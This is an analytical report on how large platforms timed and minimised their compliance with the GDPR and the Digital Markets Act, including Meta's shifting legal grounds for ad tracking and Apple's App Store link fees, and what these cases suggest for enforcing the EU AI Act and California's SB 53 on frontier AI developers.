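# Deadline Gaming and Minimal Compliance in Digital Regulation, and What They Imply for Enforcing Frontier AI Rules

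## What are deadline gaming and minimal compliance, and why look to platforms for lessons about AI?

Deadline gaming and minimal compliance are two ways for a company to respond to a legal duty while giving up as little as it can. Deadline gaming means using the timing of the duty to gain delay, whether by acting only at the last permitted moment, revealing new terms too late for anyone to examine them, or acting early to escape a coming rule. Minimal compliance means doing the least that the company can defend as meeting the wording of a rule, whether or not this serves the rule's purpose. Regulators know both from dealing with large online platforms such as those of Google, Apple and Meta. Both are now relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have had binding duties in the European Union since 2025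 and in California since January 2026.

Suppose a law gives an online marketplace six months to let its sellers take their customer records to a rival site. The engineers finish the export tool in the second month, but the company withholds it until the last afternoon of the sixth and publishes the fee for using it that evening. This is deadline gaming. The company has met the deadline, but it has kept sellers from moving their records for four extra months and given outsiders no chance to test the tool or dispute the fee. An example of minimal compliance would be a company that supplies photographs of printed pages, which no rival's software can read, because the law requires only records "in electronic form".

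Minimal compliance is different from open breach, honest error and economising on effort. If the marketplace offers no export at all and has no argument for refusing, it is in open breach. If it misreads a technical standard, delivers files without postcodes and fixes them when a seller complains, it has made an honest error. If it builds a plain spreadsheet export with no help line or extras, and rivals can load the file without trouble, it has economised on effort, which any company is entitled to do. The spreadsheet differs from the photographs because it lets sellers leave, which was the reason for the law. The difference is not cost, since the photographs may well cost more to produce.

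These borders are harder to see in real cases, mainly because outsiders cannot observe what a company knew or intended. Misunderstanding is common enough that a paper published by the OECD (1993) lists "failure of understanding" first among the sources of non-compliance. A rule's purpose is often debatable too. Better evidence comes later, from whether the company corrects a fault once someone has pointed it out, or whether it turns out to have had a fuller version ready all along.

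### Earlier research on compliance in form only

Scholars described this conduct long before there were platforms to regulate. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001) sorted responses to a tax bill into four kinds: some people pay willingly, some pay and complain, some hide the money, and those with the resources have lawyers restructure their affairs so that the tax no longer applies. She called the last kind creative compliance, which keeps to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. In one of her examples, financial firms avoided British national insurance, a levy on wages, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the levy to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was just as easy to turn into cash but wasn't traded on such an exchange. In *Financial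 Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, McBarnet (2010) drew on interviews with bankers and their lawyers to argue that banks had also treated capital rules as obstacles to design around before the financial crisis. Creative compliance is narrower than minimal compliance because it requires actively devising legal arrangements, whereas a company can comply minimally just by stopping its efforts early.

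The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied employers under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it. In Edelman (2016), *Working Law*, she argued that managers filled the gap with policies and training programmes that were often largely symbolic, and that judges came to accept these as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. This is symbolic compliance, and its most worrying feature is that what companies choose to do gradually becomes what the law means. Edelman had set out the conditions for it in a 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises: the law is ambiguous, it bears on a company's procedures, and enforcement is weak.

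The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec explained the incentive behind such programmes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). In many fields, American law reduces a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance system. Because the outward signs of such a system are easy to mimic and courts can hardly tell afterwards whether it worked, a company that profits from misconduct can buy protection with a code of ethics and a training course. Krawiec called this cosmetic compliance. She wrote that most managers no doubt sincerely want to prevent violations, but objected that the law rewards sincere and insincere companies alike and pushes the sincere ones into buying extra structures of doubtful use.

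Responsive regulation is a theory of how regulators should act, developed by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite in 1992. They observed that companies have mixed motives, so a regulator that only persuades invites calculating companies to exploit it, while one that mostly punishes destroys the goodwill of those that meant to comply. They proposed a pyramid of measures in which the regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion, moves up to harsher measures when a company does not respond, and comes back down when it does. The harshest measures matter even when the regulator never uses them. In Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an early statement of the idea, regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks". In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite also stresses that a third party must take part, because regulation that is only a transaction between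 state and business will end in capture by money.

McBarnet pointed out that the pyramid relies on the regulator escalating against non-compliance, but a company that complies creatively maintains that it has complied. The regulator has to defeat that claim, often in court, before it can impose any sanction, and even a company that loses will usually escape the stigma and penalties that attach to plain law-breaking. Krawiec made a related objection. She grouped responsive regulation with other cooperative approaches whose supporters, in her view, underestimate how opportunistically companies behave while the meaning of an incomplete law is still being settled. Neither criticism shows that persuasion is useless, but both suggest that a company with a defensible reading of the rule can make the regulator lose time on it.

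### What the platform rules require, and who enforces them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with the personal data of people in the EU. A company needs a legal ground for each use. If it relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the company must be able to show that it has it. People also gain rights to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* groups these rights with the consent options as ways of giving individuals more control. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many of the large American platforms, that country is Ireland. Authorities elsewhere can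 object to the lead authority's draft decision, and a joint board settles disputes they cannot resolve.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers because their platforms are important gateways between businesses and users. *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, by Feasey, Monti and de Streel, counts seven gatekeepers in 2025, with 23 services between them. The seven were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper has six months from designation to comply with a list of requirements and prohibitions, and for most of the seven that period ended in March 2024. For example, app stores must let developers direct users to offers outside the store.

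The Commission is the DMA's sole enforcer, but gatekeepers must first "ensure and demonstrate" their own compliance, the duty from which *Procedures in the DMA* (Van den Boom and Podszun, 2025) starts. Each gatekeeper must report on its compliance every year and appoint a compliance officer. Much of what follows is regulatory dialogue, informal talks about what would count as compliance, which the DMA does not expressly provide for. If these talks fail, the Commission has two main formal tools. A specification decision tells one gatekeeper what it must do to meet a duty. A non-compliance decision finds a breach, orders the company to end it and may impose a fine. The Commission should try to reach a non-compliance decision within twelve months of opening a case, but this is not a binding limit. The DMA has no express rule for a gatekeeper that starts complying during an investigation. Van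 den Boom and Podszun call this "delayed compliance" and argue that the Commission must still find a breach, though they concede that a broader reading of the text would let it close the case.

A company that is unsure what a rule requires and one that finds the uncertainty convenient can tell a regulator much the same thing, as interviews by Feasey and colleagues show. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 21 organisations, including three gatekeepers and 14 business users. Gatekeepers complained that the Commission was reluctant to say what would satisfy it. Many business users thought the necessary steps were fairly clear, or at least that some of what gatekeepers had done was clearly not enough. The DMA allows gatekeepers to request a specification decision, yet none had done so, which seems to undercut their complaint. Feasey and colleagues suggest that gatekeepers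 may expect a refusal or fear that a formal request would sour the dialogue or, less innocently, that they may expect a more favourable reading in private. Three gatekeepers are too few to decide between these explanations.

Competition law prohibits abuse of market power in general terms. An antitrust remedy is an order meant to end an infringement after an authority or court has found that a particular company broke the law. In the EU, the Commission issues these orders and may require changes to a company's behaviour or corporate structure if they are proportionate and necessary. Some orders name specific measures. In the 2017 *Baltic Rail* case, a company had removed a stretch of railway track to keep a competitor out, and the Commission told it either to put the track back or to remove the disadvantages that competitors faced on other routes. Other orders let the company choose how to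 comply, as the Commission's *Google Shopping* order did the same year. In the United States, the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission can bring a case before a federal judge, who writes the remedy and can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

### The two AI laws

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. If a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance, and developers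 that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, but for the first year it could not fine anyone for a breach. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they include evaluating models and restricting their access to the market. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

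California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its most demanding duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.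 The framework must also cover how they use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models and use those models internally. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties, and the law protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers.

### Why the comparison suggests itself

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all among the seven DMA gatekeepers in 2025 and also train general-purpose AI models, so legal departments that have dealt with the DMA will also handle the AI Act. The overlap is only partial, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper.

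The Commission is also involved in regulating both platforms and AI. It drew its DMA staff from its competition and digital policy departments, and the digital policy department also houses the AI Office. Feasey and colleagues found that the habits of competition enforcement, with its long written requests for information, dominated the early months of the DMA. They also point out that when a product is complex and changes fast, the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. That problem is unlikely to be easier with frontier models than with app stores.

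The DMA and the AI laws also rely on what companies report about themselves. Under the DMA the gatekeeper writes the compliance report, and van den Boom and Podszun observe that in the first round gatekeepers used it to test what the Commission would accept. SB 53 relies on self-reporting more heavily. A DMA report is evidence about a separate duty, such as opening an app store, and business users can check it against their own experience. Under SB 53 the published framework is itself a large part of the duty, and few outsiders can check it. *Let's Talk* (Krawiec, 2019), which applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three things that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, the lack of clear measures of outcome, and professional intermediaries who interpret the rules for their clients. At least the first two apply to a duty to describe how one manages catastrophic risk.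 These similarities are a good reason to find out what the platforms did, though they are not evidence that frontier developers behave the same way.

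## How did large platforms meet the GDPR's consent rules?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns most of its money from advertising that it personalises by tracking what users do. The GDPR required it to have a legal ground for that tracking. From May 2018 until November 2023, Meta relied on two grounds that did not require users' consent, and the authorities eventually rejected both.

The GDPR offers six legal grounds for processing personal data, three of which are relevant to advertising businesses. A company that relies on consent must let people refuse, so it loses the data of everyone who declines. One that relies on contract may use the data it needs to deliver what it has promised the user, and a user who dislikes the tracking can only leave the service. One that relies on "legitimate interests" may use data it needs for a reasonable aim of its own, as long as the user's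 interests do not outweigh that aim, and the tracking continues until the user objects.

### From contract to consent in five and a half years

Shortly before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Meta changed the terms of service that people had to accept to use Facebook or Instagram. Meta argued that users who accepted the terms entered a contract, that personalised advertising was part of the service, and that it therefore needed their data to perform the contract (Zhou, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On the day the law took effect, an Austrian user complained about Facebook and a Belgian user about Instagram (SCL, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million*, 2023). The Viennese privacy group noyb brought the complaints for them. The complainants argued that Meta was forcing people to consent and presenting that consent as a contract.

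Both complaints went to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead authority. In October 2021 it sent the other national authorities a draft decision on Facebook that accepted the contract ground. Some of these authorities objected that this "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", as Zhou recounts. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, overruled the DPC in December 2022. The Data Protection Commission (2023) announced its final decisions on 4 January 2023. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave the company three months to comply.

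Meta used the three months it was given to comply. On 5 April 2023 it changed its legal basis for tracking European users from contract to legitimate interests and gave them a form for objecting. The DPC had ruled out contract without naming a replacement, so Meta could present the change as complying with the order. It continued to track users who did nothing. This closely fits the definition of minimal compliance, and the timing fits deadline gaming.

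The second ground failed much faster. On 4 July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a dispute over a 2019 order by the German competition authority. It held that a company can rely on contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. It also held that Meta's legitimate interest in funding a social network through personalised advertising could not justify the tracking without consent. On 1 August, while Norway's data protection authority was threatening daily fines, Meta announced that it intended to switch to consent. In November it introduced pay-or-consent, which let users choose between accepting the tracking and paying for a version without ads.

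Relying on the contract ground let Meta avoid asking for consent for four years and ten months. More than three of those years passed before the DPC circulated its draft, and the disagreement between authorities took another fourteen months. Relying on legitimate interests gave Meta a further seven months.

### How unsettled was the law?

Meta argued in its defence that companies had lacked regulatory certainty about which ground to use. The DPC's draft is the best evidence for this. The DPC, which supervises Meta, had examined the contract ground for three years and agreed with it, and a company can reasonably rely on a reading that its own regulator shares.

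The defence weakens with time, however. In October 2019 the European Data Protection Board advised in published guidelines that behavioural advertising is generally not necessary for a contract for online services. Meta kept relying on contract as its legal ground for another three and a half years. It still had an argument, because guidelines do not have the force of a judgment and the DPC itself departed from them in 2021, but it could no longer claim that the question was unanswered.

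Meta's reliance on legitimate interests in April 2023 was harder to defend. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, had fined Amazon over its behavioural advertising in July 2021, and CNPD (2026) confirms that Amazon's unjustified reliance on legitimate interests was among the breaches. Meta may not have known the detailed reasoning, because secrecy rules prevent the authority from commenting on individual cases (CNPD, 2025), and Amazon's appeal was still open. Even so, Meta had just lost a case about tracking without consent when it chose another legal ground for doing the same thing. Legal uncertainty made this possible, but Meta resolved the doubt in its own favour each time because the data was valuable.

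### Websites that did ask for consent

Many ordinary websites did ask for consent, or appeared to. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019) monitored the 500 most popular websites in each of the then 28 EU countries, a total of 6,579 sites, from December 2017 to October 2018. By the May 2018 deadline, 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of those with an existing policy had updated it close to the date. Cookie notices appeared on 62.1% of sites, about 16 percentage points more than in January. Improvement slowed noticeably after May.

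The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so these sites had two years to prepare. Their acting late is weak evidence of deadline gaming, since a business has little reason to publish new terms long before it needs them. The content of the notices is more revealing. Degeling and colleagues also examined 28 common tools for displaying the notices and concluded that users still lacked working and usable ways to accept or refuse tracking.

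*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested consent banners against a legal minimum on 680 of the UK's 10,000 most popular websites, all of which used one of the five leading consent tools. To pass, a banner had to require a clear act of agreement, make refusing as easy as accepting, and contain no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8% passed. In an experiment with 40 participants, removing the refusal button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but the effect was large enough to show why a site that sells advertising might leave the button off the first page.

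Newer measurements show more consent banners but not much more compliance. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners and Flexible Methods for Scraping Them* (2025), by Nouwens and colleagues, covered about 254,000 websites in 31 countries. It found that 67% displayed a consent interface but only 15% were minimally compliant, mostly because the banners offered no way to refuse. The samples differ too much to treat the increase from the earlier 11.8% as a trend. The researchers found little evidence that regulators' guidance or fines had affected compliance. The choice of consent tool explained 18% of the variation, and three suppliers held 37% of the market, so a website can buy a defective banner without devising its own way around the rules.

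Even when a cookie banner meets the rules, the site may not honor the user's choice. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a program that operated the banners on 97,000 websites and compared users' stated choices with the cookies the sites set. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data after a refusal. Some of this may be careless engineering, since the program could not distinguish carelessness from intent. Either way, the effect on the user is the same, and an inspector who checked only the banner would miss it.

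### Why cross-border cases took years

Under the lead-authority system, a complaint against a company such as Meta goes from the complainant's national authority to the lead authority, which prepares a draft decision. If there is a dispute over the draft, the case goes through another round before the Board. The lead authority then issues a final decision, which the company can challenge in court. Ireland's DPC is the lead authority for so many American platforms that a large share of the most important cases depends on its pace.

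Dates from other Irish cases suggest that the investigation itself causes much of the delay. The DPC took five years and five months, from April 2019 to September 2024, to decide its inquiry into how Meta stored passwords, which ended in fines of €91 million. These dates come from the Irish High Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). Another inquiry began in July 2018 after one person asked to see the data Meta held on them. In October 2025 the DPC had only reached a preliminary draft, proposing a fine of up to €430 million, when Meta asked a court to stop it. The judge rejected all of Meta's arguments in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to €360-430m DPC fine* (2026). By then the inquiry had run for almost eight years without a final decision, and Meta's challenge accounted for only the last few months.

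Involving other countries adds time, but it also changed the outcome of the consent case. If the DPC had decided alone in 2021, Meta would have kept contract as its legal basis. A different lead authority would not necessarily have been quick. Luxembourg's took more than three years to decide the Amazon case, which began with a complaint in May 2018. noyb counts 890 cases on its website, 408 of them still pending, though these include cases within a single country.

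In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. It sets common conditions for accepting a complaint and gives both complainants and companies defined rights to be heard. It also lets authorities close simple cases early when the company has fixed the problem. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, though the most complex cases can be extended by 12 months. A simplified form of cooperation has a limit of 12 months. The rules apply from April 2027.

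If the longest permitted period of 27 months had applied to the older cases, the Facebook draft would have been due more than a year before the DPC produced it. The limit would not have affected the inquiry into WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in which the DPC produced a draft after two years. The regulation also sets limits for authorities but not for courts, and several of the largest cases have spent at least as long in court as under investigation.

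### What happened to the fines in court

By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed fines of about €4.5 billion, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The article says the main reason is that an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it. A company that appeals therefore keeps the money in the meantime. Companies had challenged all but two of the DPC's completed investigations of large technology firms, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

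Amazon's €746 million fine is the largest that a court has annulled. The company lost its first appeal in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court ruled in its favour on 12 March 2026, mainly because of how the regulator, the CNPD, had decided on the fine rather than whether Amazon had broken the law. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the CNPD had treated fault as one factor in the size of the fine. In December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision, the Court of Justice held that a regulator must establish intent or negligence before it can impose any fine. Such a ruling states what the law has meant from the start, so it applied to the earlier decision too. At a hearing in January 2026, the CNPD conceded that it had never assessed whether Amazon had acted intentionally or negligently. The judges also found that it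 had fined Amazon almost automatically, without considering whether a milder measure would have been enough.

The same judges upheld most of the breaches. Amazon had argued that consent was no real alternative to legitimate interests because it would leave less data for targeting. CMS (2026) notes that Amazon had switched to consent by the time of the hearing. Amazon did not claim that its advertising worked less well after the switch, and the court took this as evidence that tracking without consent had never been strictly necessary. On this reasoning, Amazon could have relied on consent throughout the years it spent litigating. However, the CNPD had accepted in 2021 that the breaches were unintentional and that Amazon had assessed its duties in good faith, so the case is stronger evidence that Amazon could delay compliance than that it planned to.

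Amazon and the CNPD both claimed success. In a statement quoted by Chronicle.lu (2026), Amazon said that the court had "recognised our position", while the CNPD said that its own action had brought the company into full compliance. The regulator's claim is hard to assess, because a court had suspended the regulator's orders in December 2021 and the 2023 ruling against Meta gave Amazon a separate reason to change. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reports that the regulator's president said in August 2026 that work on a new decision had begun, but that it was too early to say when it would come.

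WhatsApp's €225 million fine has been in the courts since 2021, and no EU court has yet considered whether the company broke the rules. The DPC had raised the fine on the Board's instructions, which WhatsApp tried to challenge directly in the EU's General Court. That court refused to hear the case in December 2022. The Court of Justice reversed the order in February 2026 and sent the case back for a first examination of the merits (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR*, 2026). Because WhatsApp did have the right to sue, this part of the delay is due more to the General Court's mistake than to any abuse by the company.

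The WhatsApp case delayed two of Meta's other appeals. The Irish High Court adjourned Meta's appeal against a €265 million fine over leaked user data until the WhatsApp case was over, according to Business Post's *Meta’s €265 million DPC fine appeal adjourned until EU court WhatsApp decision*. In March 2025, the Court of Appeal ordered that appeal to go ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025). Meta's appeal against the record €1.2 billion fine, over data transfers to the United States, could move forward only after the February 2026 ruling, according to Newman's *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (2026).

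Irish courts have also had to decide how an appeal against the DPC works. LinkedIn, which the DPC fined €310 million in October 2024, was still arguing preliminary issues two years later, and *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that those issues have reached the Supreme Court. The High Court's 2025 list of them includes how closely a judge should review the regulator's decision and whether a company may bring evidence that it never showed the regulator. Meta, which had nine appeals pending with its related companies, asked for a hearing of the same questions in its own case. The judge refused, partly because the regulator would have had to answer two sets of submissions. These are real gaps in Irish law, and they benefit companies with weak cases as much as those with strong ones.

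Estimates of the share of GDPR fines in doubt depend on which cases are counted. In CSO Online's *GDPR set the tone for regulatory action* (2026), the insurance broker Alliance Risk put annulled or contested fines at €2.8 billion, nearly 40% of all GDPR fines by value. The six fines it names add up to that total, including a €15 million fine against OpenAI that an Italian court annulled in March 2026. Adding just the WhatsApp and LinkedIn fines would bring the share close to half. Nick Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks the biggest fines were always going to end up in court and that companies learn from the rulings what regulators can and cannot defend, so he does not see the disputed fines as a sign of a broken system.

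Regulators sometimes win on the substance. In 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the rules on sending European data to China, for which the DPC had fined it €530 million, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026). But the court also told the DPC to reconsider its ban on the transfers, The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports. TikTok had already had the DPC's orders suspended until its appeal was decided, and the Supreme Court unanimously left that suspension in place, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute*. The suspension allowed the disputed transfers to continue during the appeal, whereas suspending a fine only delays payment.

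## How did gatekeepers time and shape their compliance with the Digital Markets Act?

The DMA removed several causes of delay that slowed the GDPR, because cases do not pass between national authorities and the duties form a fixed list with a known starting date. Gatekeepers still complied late and in stages. Apple's current terms for links to offers outside its App Store took effect in October 2026, almost 31 months after Apple's duties began. The company presents these terms as the end of its dispute with the Commission.

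### The timetable

The Commission designated the first six gatekeepers on 5 September 2023, which gave them until 7 March 2024 to comply. On 25 March 2024, 18 days after the deadline, it opened two investigations into Apple, two into Google's parent Alphabet and one into Meta. It could act quickly partly because it already knew what some gatekeepers planned. Apple had discussed its terms for links with Commission officials in October and November 2023, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025), the decision in which the Commission fined the company.

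On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its anti-steering rules and Meta €200 million over its pay-or-consent model, and gave each company 60 days to end the breach. It closed the other Apple investigation the same day without finding a breach. The Commission decided the two Google cases on 23 July 2026, fining the company €890 million. The DMA sets a twelve-month target for these decisions, which the Commission missed by four weeks for Apple and Meta and by sixteen months for Google.

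A gatekeeper that complied badly in March 2024 could therefore expect at least a year before anyone ordered it to do better. The companies did not cause all of this delay. In the steering case, the Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings within three months, and Apple answered the last request for information on 3 October 2024. The Commission issued its decision more than six months later.

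Gatekeepers have gained less time from litigation than companies did under the GDPR. Apple appealed against its designation in January 2024, and Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status* reports that the General Court rejected the appeals. Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) covered the defeat in July, more than two years after Apple's duties began to apply. Apple also appealed against the €500 million fine in July 2025, but it still had to make a provisional payment or provide a financial guarantee by the due date, unlike a company that appeals against an Irish GDPR fine.

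### Apple's terms for links out of the App Store

Developers have usually paid Apple 30% of what users spend on digital goods inside an app, or a reduced rate of 15%. A developer can avoid the commission by selling through its own website, but only if users know the website exists and charges less. Apple's anti-steering rules stopped developers from telling them so inside the app. The DMA requires Apple to let developers promote outside offers to their users and make contracts with them "free of charge". The law's explanatory preamble allows one kind of payment, a fee for initially bringing the developer a customer.

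Apple's terms on this point have changed several times, both in price and in what a link may do.

| Terms | Apple's commission on a purchase through a link | Limits on links |
|---|---|---|
| Original terms, still available after March 2024 | Not applicable | Complete ban |
| New terms, March 2024 | 17%, or 10% at the reduced rate, plus an install fee for popular apps | One link per app in each national store, only to the developer's own website |
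| Music streaming terms, 2024 | 27%, or 12% at the reduced rate | Five web addresses per national store, only on the developer's own website |
| Draft, August 2024 | An acquisition fee and a store services fee | Any number of links, to any destination |
| Terms of June 2025 | Up to 20%, from three separate charges | Any number of links, to any destination |
| Terms of October 2026 | 15%, or 10% at the reduced rate | No links for children under 13, and a parental check for users under 18 |

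Apple's March 2024 terms let developers add a link to a website but made it unattractive to use. Users first saw a warning that they would no longer be dealing with Apple, and the website then opened in a separate browser window. The link could not carry data from the app, so the developer could not fill in a customer's details in advance. Apple then claimed its commission on any digital goods the user bought on the website within seven days. A developer that used links also had to give up Apple's payment system inside its app. Apple still forbade other ways of mentioning an outside offer, such as a pop-up with the price or an "email me" button.

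Developers who wanted the right to link had to leave the original terms for ones that included the Core Technology Fee, a charge of €0.50 for each yearly install of an app beyond the first million. A commercial app with three million yearly installs would owe €1 million a year, regardless of how many users bought anything. Apple did not dispute that its original terms banned steering, but argued that the Commission should judge all its terms together, since any developer could choose the ones that allowed links. The Commission replied that each set of terms had to comply separately, and that developers had no genuine choice when one option carried extra costs.

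Music streaming services could opt for separate terms with a 27% commission, the rate Apple had also set for links in the United States after its court fight with Epic Games. Apple charged this commission on automatic renewals too. On a subscription of €10 a month, a service would at first pay Apple €2.70 a month instead of €3, but it would have to cover card processing fees itself, so few services could expect to gain much from a link.

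The Commission found that all three sets of Apple's terms broke the law. The terms restricted what developers could tell users, and Apple's fee went beyond a payment for bringing in a customer because Apple could charge it again on later purchases. The Commission ordered Apple to let developers send users to any destination, including rival app stores, and to use only neutral warnings. It allowed Apple to charge a fee for initially bringing in a customer, but not for customers the developer already had.

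Apple denied any intent or negligence, citing the novelty of the law, what it called vague explanations from the Commission, and its own good faith in the talks. The Commission concluded that Apple had been at least negligent, because officials had repeatedly told Apple that its terms fell short and Apple had made no substantial changes. The public version of the decision omits the records of those meetings, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the feedback was.

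Apple's defence of its link rules is weak, because a company can hardly read developers' right to promote offers as permission to ban them from stating a price. Its defence of its fees is stronger, because the law allows some payment, which made the meaning of "free of charge" less obvious. The Commission made some allowance for this kind of uncertainty by treating the law's novelty as a reason for a lower fine. The fine was about 0.14% of Apple's annual worldwide turnover.

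Apple's draft terms of August 2024 are the best evidence that it could have done more at the time. Ten days after replying to the Commission's preliminary findings, Apple announced terms that would remove most of the limits on links and let developers design their own messages. It invited comments but left the old terms in force. In its March 2025 compliance report, Apple referred to the proposal again and stated that it had not yet implemented any changes. Apple may have been waiting to learn whether the Commission would accept the two new fees in the draft, but it could have lifted the limits on links without introducing the fees.

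Apple acted on 26 June 2025, as the 60 days ran out. It lifted most of the limits on links and introduced three charges: 2% for acquiring a new customer, 5% for Apple's technology, and 5% or 13% for store services, depending on how many the developer used. A developer that used the full range of services could owe 20%, more than the 17% rate the Commission had just rejected, although that rate had come on top of the install fee. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), each time Apple adjusted its rules for the EU, it added new terms that helped it keep its market position.

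Apple (2026) announced its current terms on 18 August 2026, "following close collaboration with the European Commission". The new terms abolish the install fee and the separate charges for acquisition and store services. Developers may now offer Apple's payment system alongside others, though they must keep their chosen options for 12 months. Apple also made it easier for companies to run rival app stores, and it charges a 5% commission on apps from those stores. The Commission had issued preliminary findings against Apple's earlier rules for such apps on the day it imposed the fine.

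Many observers treated the new terms as a settlement, including Stanciuc (2026) in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*. Lovejoy (2026) wrote in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* that the dispute "appears to finally be over". Xinhua reports that a Commission spokesperson welcomed the changes and said the Commission would monitor how Apple implemented them. The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, said removing the install fee could make competition between developers fairer.

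Some developers who pay Apple's commissions were less satisfied. The Coalition for App Fairness' *Apple’s New EU App Store Terms Still Fail the DMA* (2026) announced an open letter from the group and 17 other organisations, including publishers and consumer groups. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026) quotes their objection that a 15% fee "is not zero". The coalition's members include Epic Games and Match Group, which have an interest in lower fees.

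Their objection is nevertheless hard to rebut from the wording of the 2025 order. The Commission allowed one fee, limited to the first acquisition of a customer, and Apple announced no such limit for its 15%. That rate is two percentage points below the one from March 2024, and the reduced rate is still 10%. Over 31 months, developers gained more freedom in how they use links and relief from the install fee, but little reduction in Apple's commission. The Commission may have decided that these gains were worth more than a longer fight over price. A spokesperson's welcome is not a formal finding that Apple complies, and Apple did not mention the fine or its appeal when it announced the terms.

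### Pay-or-consent under a second law

Four months after Meta introduced pay-or-consent, the offer also had to comply with the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to get consent before combining personal data from its different services. The gatekeeper must also offer a less personalised but equivalent version of the service to people who refuse. Meta had no free version of this kind. Its version without ads cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

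Meta had a defensible reason for charging users who refused tracking. In its July 2023 judgment against the company, the Court of Justice had accepted that a social network might offer such users an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But the Court was interpreting the GDPR, and the Commission read the DMA more strictly. In July 2024 the Commission told Meta in preliminary findings that a choice between tracking and payment did not give users the equivalent version the DMA requires.

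In November 2024 Meta added a free option with less personalised advertising and cut the subscription price by about 40%. Users of the free option would see some full-screen advertisements that they could not skip for several seconds. The revision limited how much the Commission could hold against Meta in its April 2025 decision. The Commission found a breach only from March to November 2024 and left the newer version for a separate assessment.

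Meta made only limited changes when its own 60 days ran out, and the Commission warned that daily penalties could follow. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a clearer choice. From January 2026, 22 months after the DMA's compliance deadline, users could either share all their data for fully personalised advertising or share less and see less personalised advertising.

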